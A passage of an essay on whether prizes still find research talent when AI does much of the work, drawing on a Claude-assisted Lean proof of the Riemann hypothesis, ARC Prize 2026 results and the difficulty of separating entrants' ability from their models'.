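Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Experts could certify it in a day partly because Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained an exact statement of the hypothesis. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that he had proved the same statement. There is no exact statement of the claim that an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend.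 A computer could check a proof about a formal substitute, but people would have to decide whether the substitute captured the danger.

Even in mathematics, people can easily miss a mismatch between a written proof and its code. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code still contains a solution, so the error is probably harmless. If developers made the same kind of error with a safety proof, they might rely on a guarantee that the code did not contain.

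AI labour therefore makes a quick breakthrough much more likely for alignment questions people can state exactly, such as ARC's conjecture about coincidences in neural networks. It strengthens the case for a prize less, because the companies with the best models don't need the money and outside contestants may not have access to those models. A funder with such a question might get an answer sooner by asking one of these companies to spend a week on it.

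### Whose ability wins an AI-assisted contest?

ARC Prize gives some evidence of what AI-assisted contests now reward. In its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, an entrant's program has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it. The 2026 contest offered $2 million across these puzzles, a set of unfamiliar computer games called ARC-AGI-3, and a prize for papers. ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code. It also cuts off internet access during scoring, so their programs cannot call commercial models such as GPT or Claude.

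The contest opened in March 2026, and four teams passed the 85 per cent threshold, which nobody had reached before. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, came first of 3,543 teams with 91.25 per cent, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). She also came second of 4,923 teams in the games contest, less than two percentage points behind the winner. Doing well in two different tests is better evidence of ability than one win, although the same tools and collaborators may have helped in both.

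Chen's system used other people's open AI models. The release does not separate her contribution from theirs, and models were improving quickly anyway. On the computer games, every leading commercial model scored below 1 per cent in March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000. An entrant could therefore have improved greatly over those six months just by switching to a newer model, if the rules had allowed it.

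An entry by Nicky Case and Nora Danger shows how hard it is to divide the credit. They wrote a program that searches for simple rules without using a neural network, with help from Claude on the code and research. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that the program scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles. They then combined it with the previous year's winning system, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. The older system had won with about 24 per cent, so it probably accounted for most of the combined score. The leaderboard alone does not show how much Case and Danger added, or how much of their program they owed to Claude.

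People can also raise a model's score greatly in ways that do not carry over to new problems. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which one commercial model scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game when people gave it tools they had designed for that game. With the same kind of help on an unfamiliar game, it scored zero. A contest with hidden problems can expose such narrow solutions, but it still does not separate the person's ability from the model's.

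A contest is worse at finding talent when entrants have unequal access to AI. Suppose that entrants' models and computing budgets account for half of the variation in the quality of their entries, and their ability for only a quarter. Quality then correlates with ability at 0.5. If the judges' scores correlate with quality at 0.75, they correlate with ability at only 0.38, and the winner among 200 entrants is on average near the 85th percentile of ability.

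Organisers could reduce this problem by giving every entrant the same model and computing budget. They could also run the model on its own and reward entrants only for improving on its result. These rules would still reward people who are good at directing AI systems, but a funder may want that skill, since alignment researchers increasingly use it.

The Riemann proof suggests what the human part may look like. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes building on Stepanov's work and finding a substitute for a technique that did not carry over. Claude then worked out how long a crucial chain of steps had to be, and Alpöge says it "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. His choice of approach may have shown excellent research taste, but judges could learn about it only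 from his description, not from 17 million lines of code.

Entrants may also distrust their AI tools. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related fluid equations for nearly a year and kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool. When OpenAI announced its own result, he asked whether the company had used their work. OpenAI said that its researchers and AI systems had not seen the work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A large prize would give contestants even more reason to fear that their AI supplier could become a rival.
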